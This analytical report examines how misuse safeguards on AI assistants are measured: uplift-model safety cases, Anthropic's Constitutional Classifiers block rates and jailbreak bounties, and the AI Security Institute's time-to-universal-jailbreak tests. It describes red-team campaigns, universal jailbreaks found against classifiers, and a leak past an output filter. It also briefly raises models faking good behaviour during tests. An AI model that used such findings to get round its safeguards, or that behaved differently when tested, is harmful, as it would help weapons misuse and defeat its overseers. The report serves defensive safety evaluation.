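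The average evasion time can also be misleading. E(r) is a random variable, so different attackers lose different amounts of time. If half of them obtain a jailbreak at once and the other half need 180 days of evasion, the average delay is still 90 days. But expected successes are 0.193, compared with 0.082 if every attacker loses 90 days, and the uplift more than triples because the attackers who get a jailbreak at once succeed much more often. A developer should model the whole distribution of evasion times, especially if some attackers can get a jailbreak from a friend.

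### The three-month lag and the one-month response

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless at a chosen moment after release. Novices begin attempts at random times. When the jailbreak appears, each novice keeps the progress made so far and then advances as fast as a user of the unsafeguarded assistant. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because most novices still need weeks or months of work to produce a pathogen.

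Since three months pass before risk crosses the threshold, the developer's one-month limit for corrections seems short enough. It leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak. In an extreme case, the developer would restrict access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and suggest practising the response before release.

Other developers shouldn't reuse the three-month figure. In the worked example, attackers need 150 days to do 60 days' worth of work. If evasion slows them evenly, someone who has spent 75 days when the safeguards fail has done 30 days' worth and can finish in 30 more. A month after the failure, anyone who has persisted for 105 days has therefore done the full 60 days' worth. The expected number of successes has risen from 0.082 to 0.174 a year, and the uplift has roughly tripled. If the threshold is twice the usual uplift, risk crosses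 it about 18 days after the failure.

How long a developer can safely take to respond depends heavily on how much room it leaves between ordinary risk and the threshold. A developer that releases a model with risk just under the threshold has almost no time to respond, however long the attackers' projects take.

### The claims from C0 to C3

The safety case arranges all this as a tree of claims:

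- **C0:** The assistant does not raise risk in class X above the threshold.
  - **C1:** Only one pathway, Y, could take the risk that high.
  - **C2:** With the safeguards in place and the developer's policies followed, pathway Y does not take it that high.
    - **C2.1:** The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
    - **C2.2:** The tests give a conservative upper bound on risk one month ahead.
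    - **C2.3:** That bound is below the threshold.
  - **C3:** The safeguards stay in place, or improve, throughout the deployment.

Most of the argument depends on C2.2. It requires the developer to show that the main red-team test is conservative, that the developer has accounted for bans, that the uplift model does not understate risk, and that the bound still holds if the safeguards suddenly collapse. The developer must also show that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is supported partly by a judgement that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for any newer model.

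Claim C3 has little support. It rests on the developer's own commitments and the view that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's principles don't cover theft of the model weights, so a real safety case would attach its security module to C3.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes two criticisms of frontier AI safety cases that also apply to this tree. The first is that evidence is attached directly to a claim, whereas researchers in traditional safety engineering expect an argument connecting the two. The paper makes this criticism of a different AI safety case, but Clymer and colleagues often do the same, putting only the words "expert assessment" under a claim. The second is that such cases start from a finished system. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development,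 not because they didn't crash in tests. The example safety case does better than most after release because testing continues, but it has no claim about the training stage, when a developer could have tried to remove dangerous material from the data.

### How far the six assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This approach works better for some assumptions than for others.

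The assumption that novices need at least two weeks of effort to succeed works reasonably well. Laboratory work is slow, and a cautious developer can set the minimum lower.

Another assumption is that novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more. The developer can pick a high number, but the same number determines how often it patches jailbreaks during the red-team test. If experts settle on three requests a day but an attacker with an automated agent could use thirty, the model underestimates the attacker's speed, and the developer also patches each jailbreak too soon during the test.

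The model also treats the number of attempts per year as fixed. A more capable assistant or a well-publicised jailbreak might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. In the worked example, if the assistant caused 50% more attempts, the safeguarded uplift would rise from 0.046 to 0.087. A developer can't account for this by entering a higher value of a, because a also multiplies the no-AI risk, so the uplift would rise only to 0.070. The developer would need separate numbers of attempts with and without the assistant.

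Later models make that separation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, and allow AI to change each of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats the frequency of attacks as a separate factor. Both therefore relax the assumption that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

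Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers facing safeguards make the same requests in the same order as they would without them, and only spend longer on evasion. Real attackers can skip a question, find the answer in a textbook or switch to another company's assistant. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's account of its safeguard tests, warns that attackers who encounter strong safeguards in one model could look for another that readily helps.

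If evasion in the worked example took 200 days, success would take 260 days with the assistant, compared with 200 days without AI. The model would then give a negative uplift, as though the assistant prevented attacks by wasting attackers' time. Most attackers would surely abandon the assistant long before then, so the developer should never let p_post fall below p_none.

Switching also makes the meaning of "no assistant" ambiguous. If a rival's model lets a novice succeed in 100 days, a world without this developer's assistant already has 0.189 expected successes a year, and the safeguarded assistant adds none. The calculation would be correct for one developer, but if every developer used it, each could excuse its own weak safeguards by citing the others'.

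The remaining assumption, that attempts are independent, does not affect the average number of successes as long as the developer has estimated each attempt's chance of success correctly. Dependence matters for the worst year, when a single jailbreak helps everyone at once. A threshold on average damage does not limit the damage in such a year.

### Reliance on expert judgement

The claim tree uses expert judgement as evidence in seven places, including the choice of requests, the adjustment for illegal ban evasion and every parameter the red team cannot measure. Small changes in these judgements can change the outcome. If one successful attack causes $100 million of damage, the worked example gives a residual uplift of $4.6 million a year, just under Heron's limit of $5 million. If it causes $1 billion, the same red-team evidence gives an uplift of $46 million a year.

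There is some evidence on how good such judgements are. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, experts' estimates fell back close to the baseline once they considered mitigations, including mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders and safeguards on AI models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the AI safeguards would reduce the risk on their own.

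A later exercise compared forecasts with the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation, which tested whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) predicted the result more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. A developer that asks only threat experts for its parameters may therefore be asking the wrong people, or too few kinds of people. The forecasters also expected a hypothetical fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial to go with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, so damage evidently has to be estimated separately from laboratory skill.

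Expert review can catch some errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted three false estimates in a cyberattack scenario, rewrote the reasoning to match, and warned an expert reviewer that the scenario might contain falsified values. For all three, the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. Safety cases could sensibly copy this check, but a test with three errors and a forewarned reviewer gives little reason for confidence in ordinary reviews.

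Historical cases offer another check. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines them with expert opinion and the record of comparable events to convert capability test results into an estimate of the risk of attack. But large biological attacks are so rare that past cases provide little evidence about the number of future attempts.

### Fast harms and later applications

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is poorly suited to cases where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave harms that unfold too quickly for the developer to respond as an open problem. In their worked example, the safeguards delay attackers by half a day per request, so an attack that needs two days' work and five requests would take four and a half days. Almost every attacker in the example is patient enough for that. If the same attack took 200 days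 without AI, the safeguards would remove only about 4% of the uplift, compared with 86% for the pathogen.

Many cyberattacks are also hard to test for because attackers can cause the same harm in many ways, and a request set can't cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to innocent work, reasoning that attackers who fail at these will probably fail at the others. The developer would have to defend that choice of tasks, since a safeguard that blocks one kind of malware might miss another.

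The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring ways to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests, though this is far short of using such estimates to justify a release. The approach has at least reached policy discussions, since the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the example safety case among its references.

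Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, then multiply it by a factor that depends on how the developer releases its model. Public access through an API has a factor of 1, restricted access has a lower factor, and openly released weights may have a higher one. They chose these factors for illustration and consider them the part of their harm model with the weakest sources. They would like to replace them with better evidence, including audited measurements of safeguard performance. An evasion-cost curve is one such measurement, although it would have to cover faster attacks than the ones Clymer and colleagues had in mind.

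Anterola and colleagues apply the same structure to biological risk, the domain of the 2025 example, and conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a quantitative threshold. Their objection concerns the inputs that red teaming cannot supply. A developer can still use the uplift model to find out which estimates its decision depends on, but it would be reckless to release an AI model because the calculation came out slightly below the limit.

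## Block rate in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

To fill in the uplift model, a developer has to pay people to spend weeks attacking its assistant. Measuring a block rate costs much less, because the developer can reuse a stored set of harmful prompts. Anthropic has published block rates for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. It has also paid people to attack the classifiers, so a reader can compare the block rates with what determined attackers achieved.

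### From written rules to a running score

Constitutional Classifiers are input and output classifiers that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes the constitution used for chemical weapons. Its forbidden categories range from acquiring tightly controlled chemicals to building a device that releases them. Its permitted categories include the chemistry of soap, cooking and wastewater, as well as crimes such as counterfeiting, because these classifiers are meant to stop only chemical weapons.

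A language model without refusal training then writes questions in every category and answers them. To get more examples, the researchers translate these, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless material from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting real ones by hand.

The permitted categories make the system safer as well as less likely to block harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues found that including them improved robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that more reliably separates cleaning products from nerve agents can run at a stricter setting without blocking more ordinary chemistry.

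The output classifier works while the assistant is writing. After each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If p_t is the estimate after token t and θ is the threshold, the system stops the answer at the first token where

p_t > θ.

An answer therefore gets through only if its highest score is at or below θ. When the classifier stops an answer, the user has already seen everything before that point. To test how much this matters, Sharma and colleagues cut off blocked answers where the classifier would have stopped them. In a set of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 of the shortened answers already contained harmful information.

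### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Fable 5's wider "safety margin" is an example of this trade-off. A block rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a system that refuses everything has a block rate of 100%.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals in longer conversations and have a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on single questions. On a benchmark of needless refusals, they could add at most five percentage points. Because the researchers tuned the thresholds on their own jailbreak dataset, the resulting block rate may be slightly too high, though tuning only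 two numbers leaves little room for bias.

An average over all users understates how often the classifiers wrongly block chemistry questions. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. On 1,000 chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused, and they wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test. Most users would never notice the classifiers, but a research chemist might find the assistant close to useless for some work.

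### The bounty and the automated test

The January 2025 results come from two tests, each of a different system. In the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They tried to make the prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got all ten answered. The best estimate of their total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours".

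None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unsafeguarded model's answers. Nine reports answered more than six at that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining all their reports. Four reports answered the hardest question, and more than 30 answered the easiest.

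This is a good result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it commercially unviable. The bounty also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that the software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded those responses as blocked.

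The automated test used a later version with smaller classifiers, aimed only at chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post accompanying the paper, 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

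These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts and graded the answers. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unsafeguarded model, so the 86% covers only attacks that had already worked on such a model. On a random sample of their bounty prompts, refusal training alone let through about 14%, an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The researchers therefore reported that refusal training failed against 86% of attacks on one release of the model and about 14% on another. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the bounty figures are low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the safeguards.

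The grading rules also differed. In the bounty, an answer counted if it earned half the score of an unsafeguarded answer on a checklist of technical details. In the automated test, a quarter of the topics was enough if at least two were harmful and the answer passed a further automated check that it addressed the original question.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The 339 include only people who got past the first question.

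Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, and it paid the four participants a total of $55,000. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), they each spent at least 33 hours on the task, with a mean of 50.

Participants faced easier conditions than a real attacker would. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers. Even so, participants had to adjust successful methods a lot from one question to the next. Those who already had seven answers needed at least three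 more hours of active work for the eighth.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports both the 4.4% figure and the universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers. The two results are consistent because the 4.4% describes a fixed set of prompts, while people in the demonstration could keep trying new prompts until something worked.

After February, Anthropic could hardly base a safety argument on the claim that nobody would find a universal jailbreak. Its argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 three months later depended on the claim that such jailbreaks take a lot of work to find and can be fixed quickly.

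### Five block rates for one release

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established whether the model needed them (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

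Anthropic reports these block rates for the classifiers it was preparing to release:

| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Material from an internal trial of AI help with biology | 100% |
| 10,000 prompts that apply known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bounty that had drawn out detailed answers | 98.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions | 72.3% |
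| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The second and last rows don't show what share of dangerous questions the classifiers miss, though they could be misread as showing almost none and a third, respectively. The two public tests leave out the most dangerous material, so Anthropic neither expected nor wanted its classifiers to block every question in them. A lower block rate here may even mean that the classifiers are better at distinguishing which questions should be blocked.

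A weakness of the 99.7% figure is that its 10,000 prompts come from only 25 questions, and the bounty had shown how much questions differ. If the 25 are a random sample of what an attacker would ask, and the classifiers protect all of them well, the result supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 11% of such questions are poorly protected, because 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05. Testing more jailbreak variants of the same 25 questions would not improve that bound.

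Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones people attacked in the February demonstration and had a stricter limit on false alarms, so they might be less robust.

### The argument for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy required protections that would make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic takes this to mean it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejects a numerical risk limit like the one Clymer and colleagues use, because it doesn't think anyone can yet estimate the expected damage with confidence. It measures added harm against a baseline of the tools available in 2023, so it can't justify weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's current model.

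The argument assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would make the main danger a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search and that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic expects such a jailbreak to be available on at most 10–20% of days. It bases this estimate on how hard these jailbreaks are to discover, its rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting them, and its monitoring of forums and black markets.

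Anthropic also has evidence that it can repair the classifiers quickly. Researchers took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, split them by date, and trained a classifier on machine-written variants of the earlier half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took one or two more, though deployment could add days. The false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

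A guarantee that jailbreaks work on at most one day in five to ten is more useful for a risk assessment than the 99.7% figure, but it may not be a strong one. In the Heron example, unrestricted help to novices adds $100 million of expected damage a year. If damage is again proportional to the time a jailbreak works, jailbreaks that work 10% to 20% of the time would add $10 million to $20 million a year, well over Heron's $5 million limit. Anthropic would answer that the true availability may be lower and that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Both points are reasonable, but a module that relies on this guarantee would need figures for them.

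The assumption about persistent help is also questionable. At the rate Clymer and colleagues allow, one answer every five minutes, an attacker could collect nearly a hundred answers in an eight-hour day, but couldn't ask about laboratory problems that had not yet arisen. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out without further help, but leaves this case out of its main analysis because it considers sustained help far more valuable.

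Anthropic judges several other routes unlikely, including private or black-market jailbreaks, abuse of a trusted customer's exemption, theft of the model weights, and harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to real help. When it announced the protections, Anthropic said they did not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks, so the argument would give little support to a module about attacks that need only one or two answers.

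### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further red teaming showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, because a question and an answer could each look harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the pair. They then added a less compute-intensive classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

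In the final version, the cheap screen is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the model's internal activity as its input and produces a score for harmfulness. Since the model computes that activity anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers produce more similar outputs, so adding a second one helps less.

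The researchers compared four systems by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" that red teamers found. An attack counts as one if it gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unsafeguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
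| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers also spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. These figures are encouraging, but the number of successful attacks is very small. If attackers found vulnerabilities in the final version at the same underlying rate as in the last generation, and the 14 discoveries were independent, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and half the questions between the two campaigns. The reduction in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness.

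Converting the fourth column into a block rate of 99.999% would be a serious mistake, because the denominator includes every failed experiment made while developing a working attack, and the numerator counts each attack only once, however many harmful answers it could produce.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% figure from January 2025, but the drop from the last generation in the table is about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background, and it counts every query the system would have refused, harmless or not.

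Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version, by which they mean a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as a method that works on a majority of the questions. The single high-risk vulnerability, which produced answers to at least six of the eight questions, seems to meet the second definition.

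The two-stage system is the clearest case of a high block rate alongside a universal jailbreak. Its main classifier, tested alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red teaming, let through slightly less than 1.4% of attacks. No participant in the bounty got all eight questions answered, but expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort. The recorded attacks were fixed in advance, and block rates on fixed attacks tend to overstate protection against people who adapt.

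### Using a block rate in another module

Heron's safeguards team could write a sound contract around a block rate. It would specify the version of the classifiers, the stored prompts and their source, the rule for grading answers, and the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold. The guarantee might be that at least 99% of those prompts fail. In a module that relies on it, this guarantee could support an argument that people who copy old jailbreaks will rarely succeed, or that a new classifier is no worse than the previous one at stopping known attacks. Even the second use carries a risk, because Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit their classifiers to a limited set of cases.

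The module needs a further assumption about how successes cluster to reach a conclusion about risk, and that conclusion can change enormously with the assumption. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a 50-step weapons project. A novice has a 95% chance of completing each step with full details from an unsafeguarded model, and a 50% chance with half the details. Based on their best red teamer, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full details 60% of the time and half the details otherwise. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

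If the steps are independent, the classifiers reduce the attacker's chance of finishing all 50 from about 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰), a roughly 37,000-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues take the median over simulated projects and report a reduction of about five orders of magnitude, but they stress that the model is only illustrative.

Now suppose that at every step, 60% of attackers get full details because they have a universal jailbreak, while the other 40% get half the details. A tester who sampled single questions would measure the same 60%. But the average chance of finishing the project would be about 4.6%, so the classifiers would have reduced the risk by only 40%.

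## Time to a universal jailbreak in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own experts look for a universal jailbreak and records how long they take, because a block rate does not show whether anyone has one. Heron's developer used the same kind of measurement when it guaranteed an average search time of 13 hours.

### What the institute measures

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the results as expert working time, which depends on what counts as success. For some comparisons, AISI requires the method to extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. For its best-known comparison, it requires only a high rate of compliance, and it warns that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The unit is also ambiguous,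 because "six hours" could mean six hours of work by one person or by each of four people, for a total of 24 hours.

Testers sometimes get much more access than the public. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, and live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this, so an outsider of equal skill would probably need longer than AISI did to find a jailbreak. AISI's time is also not comparable with times from testers who had only the ordinary product.

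### The 40-fold difference

AISI compared two leading models that came out six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, a difference of about 40 times. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at AISI, gives two more comparisons:

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
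|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Request category, same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Provider, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

A safeguard claim for one domain is therefore almost no evidence about safeguards in another, even for the same model. The form of access also matters, because safeguards are as easy to remove from openly released weights as from stolen ones, and the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold.

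AISI attributes the gains mainly to companies' work on defences. Across the models in a public attack competition, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be more robust because it is more capable.

AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. OpenAI concedes that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. Time to universal jailbreak measures how well safeguards achieve this.

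### The GPT-5.5 test

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse in spring 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed one long task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 2 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI gives 1 in 10. The simulation had no active defenders, and AISI stresses that such capability tests don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model. That caveat is much less reassuring when a universal jailbreak works in long tasks.

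OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final configuration because of a configuration problem, which OpenAI says was in the version it gave AISI. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* instead places the problem in the deployed version. If OpenAI is right, the public version may have worked as intended.

OpenAI does have other evidence for the launch version. It hired outside red teams, and the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that these teams had found and OpenAI had verified. This block rate covers only known attacks, so it does not measure how long an expert would need to find a new one.

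The six-hour result therefore applies to a system that OpenAI had replaced by launch. Under a contract like Heron's, the guarantee would have expired with the first update. The updates probably lengthened the search, since they closed at least one route, but measuring by how much would require a new search. OpenAI reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.6 that summer, it again found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours.

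### One search is one draw

Heron's 13-hour guarantee assumed the same chance of success in every hour. If λ is the discovery rate per hour and T is the length of the search, this means that

P(T > t) = e^(−λt)

and the average search takes 1/λ hours. A jailbreak after six hours is a single draw of T. It is compatible with an average of 2 hours, because about 5% of searches would then last six hours or longer. It is also compatible with an average of 117 hours, because about 5% of searches would then end within six.

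A module that relies on this claim may depend more on how quickly lucky attackers succeed than on the average time. If the average is 2 hours, one search in ten succeeds within 13 minutes. From a single six-hour result, a developer could therefore guarantee with 95% confidence only that nine in ten equally skilled teams would need at least 13 minutes.

The 40-fold difference is similarly uncertain. If both models had the same average search time, the second search would still last at least 40 times as long as the first in about one of every 41 pairs of tests, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The result is decent evidence that the second model was harder to break, but the size of the difference is poorly known.

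Even this calculation is generous, because the 10 minutes hardly measure a search. Davies says the team used a public attack it already knew. The second model required a new one. The difference between applying a known attack and inventing a new one matters to attackers, but the two times are not draws from the same kind of process.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the average time, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 33 independent searches of each version. The work this takes grows as the safeguards improve, from about 200 hours for a version that takes six hours to break to about 33,000 hours for one that takes 1,000.

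### When the testers find nothing

If testers stop before they find a universal jailbreak, they know only that finding one takes longer than the time they spent. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Dropping such searches from the data, or recording them as if testers had found a jailbreak when they stopped, makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

For example, one team breaks Heron after 10 hours, another after 20, and a third gives up after 60. Averaging only the two successes gives 15 hours, and counting the third search as a success gives 30. If the discovery rate is constant, the proper estimate is the total search time divided by the number of discoveries, or 90/2 = 45 hours.

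If nobody finds anything in 1,000 hours, this method estimates a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The developer can still calculate an upper bound by finding the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−1000λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 0.003.

With 95% confidence, the rate is at most about 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of outside effort would be expected to yield 30. (This counts two people who find the same jailbreak twice and ignores the effect of repairs.)

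Ten thousand hours of jailbreaking effort is not much for a popular product to attract. Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 attracted about 3,700 hours in a week. Some outsiders report the jailbreaks they find to the developer. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement of a bounty programme through which selected researchers can submit universal jailbreaks.

Thirty jailbreaks is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true number could be zero. But even at a much lower rate of one discovery per 10,000 hours, there is a 90% chance that the 1,000-hour test would find no jailbreaks and a 63% chance that the public would find at least one in its 10,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the public should expect to find less than one, the developer would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, or roughly 15 years of full-time work by one expert.

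### Why the rate is probably not constant

Testers usually try known attacks first, so their chance of success is high in the first few minutes and drops when those attacks run out. It may rise again as they learn how the classifiers react. The four people who passed every question in Anthropic's demonstration each spent at least 33 hours on it, which suggests that preparation matters a lot.

The shape of this curve can change the forecast enormously. Take one long search, and let the expected number of discoveries after t hours be

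3 × (t/1000)^k.

A clean 1,000-hour test can't show which value of k is right, because every value gives the same upper bound of 3 at 1,000 hours. At 10,000 hours, the bound is 30 if the rate is constant (k = 1), 300 if the rate grows in proportion to the time spent (k = 2), and about 9 if it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the time (k = ½).

A constant rate also makes all hours interchangeable, so 10,000 people who each try for an hour would be as dangerous as 100 people who each try for 100 hours. But if a new jailbreak takes 30 hours of groundwork, nobody in the first group would finish the groundwork alone, while the second group would have 7,000 hours left after it. Members of the first group might share what they learn, though.

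Attackers also improve over the years. Davies reports that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching for jailbreaks, expert hours stop being a good measure of the effort required, and the contract would also need a limit on computing power.

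OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives some information about the shape of the curve. An attacker that adapts to the model's answers gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. The pass rate at each n corresponds to P(T > t), with attempts in place of hours. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the pass rate would be (1 − p)ⁿ, so a different curve would show that the chance varies. However, the test covers the main model without its production classifiers, so it can't give a search time for the whole system.

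### What the search time leaves out

The time needed to find a jailbreak does not apply to people who reuse a published one, so Heron's contract excludes them. Of AISI's figures, the 10-minute result comes closest to measuring reuse, but an expert produced it.

AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. This is surely right, so expert times understate the protection against novices who work alone. But AISI doesn't estimate how much longer, so Heron's risk assessors could not include this in their calculation.

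Expert hours also exclude the delay caused by account bans. The developer can measure that delay in a separate test and add it, as Clymer and colleagues do, but must then avoid counting the same bans again elsewhere in the safety case.

Repair time is missing too, although it made the difference between about $2 million and $8 million of damage in the earlier Heron example. A simple model shows how search time and repair time combine. Outsiders as skilled as the testers spend H hours a day searching for jailbreaks in Heron, and each discovery takes m hours on average. Every discovery becomes public at once, and the developer closes it after w days. If discoveries happen at random, the share of time during which at least one jailbreak works is

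1 − e^(−Hw/m).

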